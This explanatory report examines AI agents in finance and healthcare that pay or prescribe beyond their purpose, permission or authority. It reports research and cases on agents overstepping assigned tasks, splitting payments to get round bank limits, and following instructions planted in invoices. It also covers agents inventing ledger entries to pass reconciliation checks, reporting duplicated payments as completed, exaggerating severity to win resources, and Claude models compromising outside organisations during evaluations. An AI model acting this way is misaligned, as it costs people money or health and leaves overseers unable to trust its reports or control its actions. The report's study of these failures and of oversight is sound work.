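# When AI agents pay or prescribe beyond their limits: failure cases in finance and healthcare, and the oversight that would have prevented them

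## Agents that handle money and medicines

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment order, rather than only producing text. Companies and clinics have begun to give agents narrow jobs with money or medicines, such as matching a firm's bank records against its books, buying what a consumer asked for, or renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets. These agents can make unintended payments or issue unsafe prescriptions. Whether anyone can catch a mistake in time depends partly on how agents work and partly on the steps that payments and prescriptions go through. Both processes have a stage after which a correction requires someone else's cooperation or comes too late.

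### How an agent works

An agent, as the programmer Willison defines it, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At its centre is a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own the model can only write, so developers add tools, which are pieces of software that can, for example, search a ledger, read an inbox or submit a payment to the bank. The model receives a written description of each tool. When its output names a tool and the inputs for it (for a payment, the account and the amount), the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another step, and the process repeats until it gives a final answer, reaches a limit on the number of steps, or stops to ask a person something.

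In *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps and the model carries out some of them, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step. They recommend agents for work where nobody can predict the number of steps, and they warn that errors can compound because each step builds on the result of the previous one.

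Payment runs and repeat prescriptions are mostly predictable, so they may not need an agent. Damle (2025) argues in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* that fixed scripts often suit stable work such as payroll better. The main reason to use an agent is to handle cases that no script anticipated, such as an invoice with a garbled reference number or a patient who describes a side effect indirectly. An agent is also most likely to guess wrong in these cases.

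An agent needs credentials, such as a password, secret key or digital token, before a payment or prescription system will accept its requests. These credentials determine what the agent can do, which may be more than its job requires or the law allows. Six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treat such excess access as a central risk in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They also warn about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or invoice. The model may follow the instruction because it receives both the document and its owner's instructions as text.

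### The path of a payment

A business payment usually starts with an invoice. Somebody in the accounts department compares the invoice with the original order and the record of delivery, and a manager approves it. A clerk or a program then prepares a payment order, which states the recipient's account, the amount and the date. The payment order stays inside the firm until a person releases it by using the firm's banking credentials to instruct the bank. In a careful firm, that person is not the one who prepared it. Settlement follows, when the payer's bank passes the money to the recipient's bank, which credits the recipient.

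The firm can delete the order at no cost until its release. After settlement, the money is in somebody else's account and the payer can only ask for it back. Euro transfers follow the common rules of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA). Under these rules, the payer's bank can send a recall for a transfer that was a duplicate, a technical error or a fraud, as a manual from the software company SAP explains. The bank has 10 working days to send the recall for a duplicate or technical error, and up to 13 months for fraud. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) also has a separate procedure for recalls that the payer requests.

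The payments company Tazapay tells its customers that a payment recall is always a request. It says the recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking business days, but generally needs the recipient's consent to take the money back out of the account. Britain's Faster Payments system has no recall message of its own, and banks there ask one another for the money outside the scheme's rules. CFONB, the French banking standards body, describes a reversal procedure for banks that have sent a transfer twice or got an amount wrong through a technical fault. Even then, the recipient has to agree, either case by case or in a contract signed beforehand, and a bank cannot use the procedure on a customer's behalf.

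An ordinary transfer may leave some hours between release and settlement, in which a quick phone call can help, but an instant transfer leaves only seconds. Mambu's *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates* (2025) gives limits of five, seven and nine seconds for the stages of an instant euro transfer, under rules that took effect in October 2025. Banks can request a recall of these transfers too, but the recipient's side can refuse, according to Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. In practice, then, release is the point of no return for a bank transfer. Card payments are easier to reverse, because a cardholder can dispute a charge with the card issuer afterwards.

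### The path of a prescription

A renewal continues a medicine a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. An initial prescription starts one the patient is not already taking. Either one begins with a request. The prescriber checks the patient's record (the diagnosis, allergies, other medicines, recent test results) and writes an order, which usually goes to a pharmacy electronically. A pharmacist checks the order again for a wrong dose or a dangerous combination, and dispenses the medicine. The patient then takes it at home, usually unsupervised.

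Unlike a payment, which is released at a single moment, a prescription becomes harder to correct in stages. The prescriber can cancel the order while it waits at the pharmacy. Once the pharmacy has dispensed the medicine, no professional stands between it and the patient, so somebody has to reach the patient, and nobody can take back the doses already swallowed. An unsafe 90-day renewal can do harm every day for ninety days, though somebody may notice the error in that time. How much that time helps depends on the harm, since a severe allergic reaction can come within minutes, whereas kidney damage can build for weeks while the patient feels well.

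A pharmacist is a trained outsider with a duty to question a medication order. Payments have no equivalent, and the recipient's bank does not check whether the payer owed the money. However, the pharmacist often sees only the order and the pharmacy's own records, and so can approve an order that is correctly written but wrong for the patient.

### Two narrow jobs and one shared word

In finance, reconciliation means matching two sets of records, usually a bank statement and a ledger, and explaining the differences. A reconciliation bot pairs each line of the statement with a ledger entry that has the same amount and a similar date or reference. Some items in either record have no match, such as a bank fee that nobody entered, a cheque that the recipient has not cashed, or an invoice that the ledger shows as paid although no money left the account. The bot proposes explanations where it can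 and passes along the rest. This work involves only reading and annotating records, so it doesn't require a tool that sends money, though a firm may supply one for convenience.

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medicine lists from different sources to find out what the patient actually takes. The clinic's list, the pharmacy's dispensing history and the patient's own memory often disagree. Clinicians have no record as reliable as the bank balance that bookkeepers use to settle most discrepancies, because every list may omit the herbal remedy or the painkillers borrowed from a spouse.

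A prescribing assistant depends on that comparison. Doctronic, an American health technology company, runs one in Utah under an agreement with the state. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a page by the law firm Dinsmore, describes how it works. The assistant first verifies the patient's identity and that they are in Utah. It then asks structured questions about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, changes in health and other medicines, and checks the answers for warning signs and drug interactions. If it finds a problem, it escalates, meaning that it hands the case to a human clinician without acting on it. Otherwise, it sends the prescription renewal straight to the patient's pharmacy for a $4 fee.

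The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days and rules out new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled substances. The system blocks controlled substances with hard stops, which are software rules the agent cannot override. The record check is more doubtful. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the office considered whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual in-person provider. Without that record, an assistant relies heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to type.

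### In use by December 2026

Consumer agents have moved quickly towards users' money. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. It later let some American subscribers link their accounts at any of more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask ChatGPT about their spending, iAfrica reported. In September 2026 it launched Dots, personal agents that take on continuing tasks and look for useful things to do without a prompt. On December 2 it opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

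Eligible subscribers in the United States can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), the user confirms the item, total and card for every purchase by face or fingerprint, and the agent never receives the real card number. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). A password gives the agent much broader access than a substitute card number, because the agent can then do whatever the account allows.

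Muse, the rival agent from Facebook's owner Meta, became available on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and that Meta had to ask the payment processor Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta says that each purchase needs a separate approval even when the shopper has saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). So both companies ask for prior approval (a human must agree before the action takes effect) at the moment of payment. The volumes are still small next to ordinary shopping. The Korean report *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026) put the AI share of Black Friday payments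 below 1%.

Much less is public about agents inside company accounts departments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, 13 of which were platforms for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. It also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Both figures are a year or more old and probably too low by now. Neither isolates accounts departments or agents that can release a payment. The index also leaves out products built for a single field, so it would not include a dedicated reconciliation bot.

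AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off is rarer and easier to trace, because it needs a government's permission. Utah grants it through agreements that change how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Doctronic's pilot for renewing prescriptions began in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). A second company, Legion Health, had authorisation to renew some psychiatric medicines but had not started by December 2 (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). In October the state approved its first pilot for initial prescriptions, for acne and under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).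 Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have advanced bills that would license autonomous AI healthcare providers (PYMNTS, *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*).

### What counts as evidence

Evidence about how these agents fail comes from real incidents, controlled tests and constructed cases, and it is easy to conclude too much from any of them.

A real incident proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, with the safeguards already in place, and it may show how much damage the failure did. Incidents provide little evidence of how often failures happen, because someone has to notice and report each one, and few companies publish how many actions their agents took without trouble. Noticing a failure may be harder than reporting it, since an action taken with an agent's valid credentials looks legitimate in the log.

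In a controlled test, researchers set the task and know the right outcome, so they can run it many times, count the failures and change one condition to see what difference it makes. In ShellBench, a recent benchmark that draws on more than ten million anonymised real interactions, the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time, 凤凰网 reported. That figure covers everyday tasks in general, so it doesn't show how often an agent pays the wrong person. Test conditions also differ from working ones, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Outsiders often have no tests to read. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they examined.

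Incident reports and tests can give different results without either being wrong. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but an outside team that deliberately tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. At that stage, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The lack of reported serious incidents therefore reflected the assistant and the practitioner working together, and could not show how the assistant would perform alone.

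A constructed case is an invented but realistic example that shows a mechanism. The six cyber security agencies use one about a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The case doesn't show how likely such an attack is, but readers can follow each step and ask which safeguard would have stopped it. Incident reports seldom give enough detail for that.

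## What it means to exceed a boundary

An agent that handles money or medicines exceeds a boundary when it acts outside its purpose, its permission or its authority. Its purpose is what the person or firm deploying it wants it to do. Its permission is what its credentials and tools technically let it do. Its authority is what law, contract or licence entitles the agent, or those it acts for, to do.

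People usually state a purpose in ordinary language and leave part of it unsaid. Permissions are software settings, so an engineer can list them exactly. Authority comes from documents such as a bank mandate or Doctronic's agreement with Utah. Software enforces permissions automatically, but it enforces purpose and authority only where somebody has translated them into settings.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, draws a similar line between the actions a platform lets an agent take and the subset that somebody has assigned to it. A violation is an action that changes something and that the platform allows but nobody has assigned. Kanchi compares this to an engineer who has access to a company's live systems and restarts another team's service unasked. The restart is unauthorised even though no control prevented it. Kanchi also recounts Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that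 Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during security evaluations, in the false belief that everything they could reach was in scope.

### How the boundaries come apart

All the examples in this table are constructed.

| | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted but not wanted | A firm asks its agent to list unmatched items. The agent also moves €2,000 between the firm's accounts to clear a difference. | A doctor asks for draft renewals to review. The assistant sends them straight to the pharmacy. |
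| Wanted but not permitted | A manager wants the agent to pay €12,000 in rent today, but the bank rejects anything over €10,000 from the agent's login. | A clinic wants its assistant to renew a patient's tablets, but the pharmacy system rejects the assistant's login. |
| Wanted and permitted but not lawful | A firm tells its agent to pay an old supplier, unaware that the supplier is now under sanctions. | A company wants its assistant to raise a patient's dose and the software allows it, but the company's agreement with the state rules out changes of treatment. |
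| Inside all three but harmful | The agent pays a genuine bill on its due date, as instructed, and leaves too little in the account for the next day's wages. | The assistant renews a blood pressure tablet at the same dose. The patient's kidneys have worsened, but nobody has tested them since the last renewal. |

Researchers have mostly tested for actions that a system permits but the user does not want. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented real cases, including 28 in finance and 26 in healthcare. Each task combines an instruction with a list of actions that the user did not authorise but the test software still allows. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The tasks deliberately put agents under pressure, so this figure is not a rate for everyday use.

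When an agent attempts an action that is wanted but not permitted, the action fails, and the danger is what the agent tries next. It might split the rent into two payments of €6,000. The bank would accept both, and the agent would have bypassed a limit that somebody set for a reason. The clinic's assistant might find a nurse's saved password and log in with it.

Unlawful actions can be hard to spot, because the owner is content and the software allows them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, matched examples of overreach to data protection and cybersecurity laws in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The most frequent match was the EU's rule against processing more personal data than a task needs. They caution that a match does not establish a breach. Still, an agent can raise a legal question just by reading a file, before it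 pays or prescribes anything.

### How official and technical bodies define the problem

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warns that AI agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". FINRA doesn't define these words, but "actual or intended" seems to allow that what a user granted may differ from what the user meant. For example, a broker might give an agent access to every client account but want it to work on only one. FINRA lists acting without human approval as a separate risk. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a commentary by Ruppert, a FINRA executive, adds that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A bookkeeper may know of an unwritten rule that the firm never pays a certain supplier before the end of the month.

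*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security community OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a language model lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It gives three root causes, all of which can apply to a reconciliation bot. The bot has excessive functionality if its ledger tool can also send payments, excessive permissions if its login reaches accounts it doesn't need to see, and excessive autonomy if it can release a large payment without anyone confirming it.

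OWASP (2026) has since ranked excessive agency third among the risks of applications built on language models. It ranked sixth in 2025, according to the security company ReversingLabs. ReversingLabs also reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incident records and could classify 6,639 of them, but gave practitioners' votes three quarters of the weight. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' concerns more than recorded incidents.

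Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes five kinds of harmful outcome in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised actions, which fall outside the agent's "permitted scope or authority". Its example of an unauthorised action is one the agent takes without seeking the human approval that an instruction or company policy requires. Elsewhere IMDA uses "authority" to mean the range of actions that an agent's tools allow, which is permission, so its definition combines purpose with permission.

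OWASP's definition applies to a system, whereas FINRA's and IMDA's wording applies to what an agent does. Suppose a reconciliation bot has a payment tool that it doesn't need and has never used. In OWASP's terms it already has excessive functionality, but it has done nothing that fits FINRA's or IMDA's wording. If it then pays a bill that nobody asked it to pay, all three descriptions fit. If its job is to pay bills and it enters the wrong amount, IMDA's "erroneous" fits best. None of the three has a separate category for a lack of legal authority, so the payment to the sanctioned supplier doesn't clearly fit any of them.

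### The confused deputy

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for one version of this problem, in which a program misuses its own privileges on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. The company stored its billing records in the same directory, and one user entered the billing file's name for the notes. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

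Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of powers from the company and another from the user, and could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two sets, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

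In a constructed case, an agent reads a firm's invoices and holds its bank login. A supplier's invoice contains an instruction to send the money to a new account. The supplier has no access to the firm's bank, but the agent does, and it may follow the instruction using the firm's login. A token that works only for payments to one approved account would prevent this particular loss.

Prompt injection of this kind is harder to prevent than the compiler's mistake because the model reads both its instructions and the invoices as text. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation therefore lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates the absence of such attacks to the integrity of information flow. Roughly, that means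 untrusted input should not influence a trusted action. In the invoice case, the bank login works as designed, and the failure is that a stranger's text determines where the money goes.

### Error, fraud and attack

An ordinary error is the right kind of action done badly. One way to distinguish it from a boundary violation is to ask whether doing the action correctly would have made it acceptable. An agent whose job is to pay bills makes an ordinary error if it enters €15,400 instead of €1,540, because paying the correct amount would have been acceptable. An agent whose job is to match records violates a boundary if it pays a bill at all, whatever the amount. The €15,400 payment would be both an error and a boundary violation if the firm had told the agent never to pay more than €10,000.

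A user commits fraud by deceiving an agent they are entitled to use, as when an employee uploads an invoice for goods that never arrived or a patient hides a new symptom to get a refill. The agent may do what its deployer would want if the facts were as presented, and the person, rather than the agent, has exceeded a boundary. An outside attacker has no right to instruct the agent, and when a prompt injection succeeds, the agent itself exceeds its purpose for the attacker's benefit.

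OWASP's definition ignores the cause of the overreach, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit damage. The cause matters more for deciding who bears the loss and for interpreting the statistics. Kanchi excludes prompt injection, and Cao and colleagues count only overreach that arises from the agent's own pursuit of its task. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks and found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tedious approved procedure, and in 17.6% under malicious injection. A firm that only screened its invoices for hidden instructions would miss much of the overreach that occurs under ordinary pressures.

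### Three hard cases

Suppose a firm owes a supplier €8,000, due on the 30th, and an agent that should only match records pays it on the 5th. The debt is genuine, the amount is right and the supplier is entitled to the money. The agent has still exceeded its purpose, because the firm might have needed the cash or wanted to dispute the goods, and the date of payment was its decision. (If the firm had told the agent to pay suppliers promptly, the early payment would be within its purpose.)

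Zhang and colleagues take the same view of an agent that deletes emails after its user asked only for suggestions, even if every deleted message was junk. In their tests on 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Because agents in these tests showed little more restraint when an action would do harm, even a harmless early payment is better treated as a warning.

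Nearly all the definitions require an action, so they don't easily cover an assistant that withholds a renewal. Kanchi counts only actions that change something, and IMDA's five kinds of harmful outcome are all things that an agent does. Yet a patient who runs out of epilepsy tablets because an assistant did nothing may be seriously harmed. An assistant that neither renews nor escalates has failed to fulfil its purpose, which is different from exceeding it. But if it was instructed to pass doubtful requests to a clinician and closes one itself, it has exceeded its boundary by making a decision that nobody assigned to it.

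Counting only violations also makes agents that do very little look better than they are. Of the 13 models that Cao and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Maverick overstepped least often, in 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of its tasks. Cao and colleagues therefore report how often a model completes a task without overstepping. A similar measure for a prescribing assistant would have to count the patients who went without their medicine.

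The third case is an instruction such as "sort out the overdue bills", which could mean listing them, querying them or paying them. Missing information like this seems to explain much of what looks like disobedience. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports tests of three coding agents, each with an automatic checker that approves or rejects proposed actions. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Neither the user's request nor the tools' output had explicitly prohibited 132 of these 143 actions. In 384 reruns with explicit rules, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

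When an instruction doesn't cover a case, Cao and colleagues draw the boundary partly from "implicit professional norms". That works reasonably well in bookkeeping and medicine, which have many such norms. For example, a bookkeeper knows without being told not to pay a bill that the firm is disputing. When no norm covers the case either, the agent has no definite purpose to exceed, though the limits set by its permissions and the law still apply. Much of the fault for a bad result then lies with whoever wrote the instruction.

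The agent can also ask the user. Zhang and colleagues found overstepping in 14.0% of runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which it did not. This is only a correlation, and their simulated user was always available, unlike a busy manager. Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions. One agent, told to send a performer's show dates to a booking agent, also sent the venues and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went too far, but an AI reviewer did not.

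### Does a narrow job make an agent safe?

A reconciliation bot or renewal assistant may seem safe because it has one small job. The argument needs several premises:

1. A narrow job description comes with equally narrow permissions.
2. Even if the permissions are broader, the agent will keep to its job.
3. Nothing within the job can do serious harm.

Either of the first two premises would be enough to keep the agent within its job, but the argument also needs the third.

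An agent's permissions often don't match its task. Kanchi points out that companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign tasks that may change by the hour. The paper cites an incident involving Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. An agent whose only task was to sort incoming issue reports shared credentials with the system that released new versions of the software. An attacker compromised the agent through prompt injection, and an unauthorised version went out.

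Whether agents keep to their jobs voluntarily depends on the model and the situation. The most capable models that Cao and colleagues tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. These rates are high by design, because every task in the test includes a tempting shortcut. But the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since on 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run completed the job without overstepping. Cao and colleagues also found that more capable models overstepped more. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, perhaps because three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, leaving little variation to compare.

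Kanchi studied what prompts an agent to leave its assigned work. In a simulation, two agents each had to get a software release through a shared system before a deadline. Either could cancel the other's work, though a written record assigned each agent only its own. When the list of suggested actions left out the rival's work, no agent interfered with it, even though the tool to do so was always available. When the agents were competing, the list included the rival's work and the gain from interfering was spelled out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. A reconciliation screen with a "pay now" option beside every unmatched bill might have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested one.

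Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness to the other agent, and much less often about whose work it was. The lack of interference is encouraging, but a model that holds back to avoid harm might still make an early payment that looks helpful.

A prescribing agent can do serious harm while staying within its job, since a renewal at the same dose can injure a patient whose health has changed. Kanchi's second simulation shows how harm can also occur despite an enforced boundary. Two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for one escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. Without any safeguard, the rival agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. A monitor that blocked any action on the other agent's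 incident cut both figures to zero. Some agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incident to get the slot, and the monitor allowed it because the incident was theirs. The exaggeration caused no missed deadlines under the monitor, but it caused one when an AI checker replaced the monitor.

Giving an agent a narrow role is much more useful when software enforces the limits than when they appear only in a job description. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules over a single "all-powerful" one, though it warns that narrow agents can work against each other, as when one offers refunds and another blocks them. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that restricted agents are less able to find and repair their own faults, and that fast feedback would do more for safety than further controls.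 Relying on feedback may suit software that a programmer can restore in minutes, but feedback on a bank transfer or a dispensed medicine often arrives too late to reverse it.

In medicine, however, restricting an assistant's access can also withhold information it needs. Limiting a renewal assistant to the current prescription prevents it from misusing the rest of the patient's record, but also from checking a kidney test result that would have shown it should not renew the drug.

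## How a reconciliation agent comes to make a wrong payment

A reconciliation agent should only compare records and explain the differences, so several things have to go wrong before it pays somebody twice. The hypothetical case below follows one invoice through these failures. Researchers have measured most of them separately, in controlled tests of agents on bookkeeping and payment tasks.

### One invoice, three payments

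A firm owes a supplier €48,200. A clerk pays the invoice through the bank's website and leaves it open in the ledger until the next reconciliation. The bank takes a €25 fee out of the transfer, so the bank statement shows a transfer of €48,175 and a charge of €25, while the ledger still shows an unpaid invoice for €48,200.

The firm's agent lists whatever it cannot match as exceptions. A manager tells it to "clear all exceptions". The agent can also start payments, because the firm gave it the same bank login that its bill-paying software uses.

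The agent sees an open invoice and a transfer to the same supplier for €25 less than the invoice, and infers that the transfer did not pay it. Declining to match the two automatically is reasonable, since the firm may buy from this supplier every month and the transfer could be for another invoice. But a bookkeeper would notice that the bank charge on the same day, which the agent could also see, explains the difference exactly.

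The agent finds no matching payment and concludes, without good reason, that no payment was made. A match can be missing for many reasons, and a deducted fee is one of the most common. Even if the supplier insisted on the full amount, the firm would owe only another €25.

The agent now has an instruction to clear the list and a tool that sends money. In bookkeeping, clearing an exception means explaining it, but the agent reads "clear" as in clearing a debt and orders a payment of €48,200. Even if the bill really were unpaid, nobody had asked the agent to pay bills, and the size of the sum was reason enough to ask first.

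The bank makes the payment, but its reply never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout error, which doesn't show whether the payment went through, so it sensibly checks the statement. The bank updates the statement only once an hour, so the payment isn't there yet. The agent infers that the order failed and sends it again. The bank pays again, and this time its confirmation arrives.

The agent marks the invoice as paid, records the original €48,175 as an advance to the supplier and the €25 as a bank charge, and reports that no exceptions remain. The firm has sent €144,600 for a €48,200 invoice, €96,400 more than it owed. The extra payment will soon appear on the statement as a new exception. If the agent explains it as another advance, the manager may not notice the error until the supplier calls.

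### When the goal is an empty list

An exceptions list gets shorter when the agent finds the true explanation for a difference, but also when it pays a bill twice, deletes an entry or invents one. An agent told to empty the list therefore does equally well by any of these methods, unless somebody checks the explanations.

Models invented entries in AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose that had them close the books of a real software business month by month. They kept passing the test's reconciliation checks even as their books went wrong. A model could pass the checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", Penrose explained in a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion, although the prompts explicitly forbade this. Commenters there pointed out that human bookkeepers also sometimes force accounts to balance, using what they call plug entries.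 The invented transactions were only entries in the books, but an agent that can send money could also make the figures agree by sending a payment.

The problem also occurs outside accounting. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation described customer support agents that closed tickets to satisfy a "resolved" flag without solving the customer's problem.

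The harm a wrong inference can do depends on what the agent has permission to do. Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, told Accounting Today that her assistant mistook a client's legitimate course purchases for duplicates and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. The assistant had read-only access, so she could decline. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, let an experimental agent edit the books of a fictional company. When two invoices arrived from the same vendor, for the same amount, on the same day, the agent deleted one as a duplicate without asking. Both agents saw duplicates where there were none, which is the opposite of the mistake in the constructed case. Telling an agent to watch for duplicates may therefore make it miss fewer real ones but flag more legitimate transactions.

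### Stale records and repeated payments

An agent works from records that can be out of date, such as an hourly statement, a ledger that nobody has updated yet, or its own earlier notes. Johnson found that an agent editing her files would overwrite her changes with its own earlier version, even after she saved an instruction telling it not to.

Stale records are especially dangerous after a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. The models were told to make every action happen exactly once. Some requests that appeared to fail had failed, some had succeeded, and others were still in progress. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress,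 the check found nothing, and the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

In the constructed case, the payment has succeeded but the statement does not show it yet. Li found that when agents checked the records after a missing reply, they caused duplicates in 13.4% of runs if the records lagged and in 0.8% if they were current. Agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check an action than when they could check it, because without a check they usually asked a human, so a lagging statement can be worse than no statement.

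Li proves that no amount of care by the agent fully solves this. Suppose a payment order times out because it failed. To get the bill paid, the agent must resend the order at some point. Now suppose the order is only delayed. Until it goes through, the agent sees the same thing as if it had failed. If the delay lasts past the point at which the agent would resend a failed order, the agent resends this one too, and the firm pays twice. Waiting helps only when the bank guarantees a maximum delay.

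Duplicates are less common when the receiving system can recognise a repeated request. When Li let agents attach a unique reference to every action for this purpose, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Ordinary software that retries failed requests automatically, without notifying the model, raised duplicates to about half of all runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect a duplicate.

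### Wrong amounts and misleading documents

A payment can also go to the right supplier for the wrong amount, because number formats differ between documents and software. In payment systems that take amounts in whole cents, an agent must enter €48,200 as 4,820,000, and if it enters 48,200 it pays €482. A German invoice uses a comma before the cents, so "482,00" means €482, but a program that ignores the comma reads 48,200 and pays a hundred times too much. Losing a minus sign can turn a refund into a bill. Models that copy bank statements into spreadsheets have lost minus signs, dropped rows and transposed digits, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

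An attacker can plant an instruction in an invoice, and an agent that mistakes it for one from its owner may pay the attacker. A dishonest seller can also overcharge or bill twice without planting any instruction. Srivastava and Paul's *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that these old card frauds now work on automated buyers at machine speed.

### Tests on bookkeeping

AccountingBench used a year of data from a company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared each model's balances with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances. In later months, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, Public Accountant reported. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then struggled to correct them.

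Those models are now out of date. In January 2026, *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) described a simpler experiment inspired by Penrose's. Claude Opus 4.5 received a year of bank and card-processing records from a small software business with about $20,000 in revenue. The model asked who owned the business, what the opening balance was and what an unfamiliar $300 expense was for. It produced the accounts in about six minutes, and the closing balance matched the real accounts to the cent. Moriarity calls the task relatively easy, but reports the same result for a business with many more transactions. The questions probably mattered, since the agent in the constructed case would have avoided the whole loss by asking one.

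*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to AccountingBench and is much harder. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies whose files contain deliberate contradictions. Nine models attempted every task eight times, and a grading model checked each answer against about 14 criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts.

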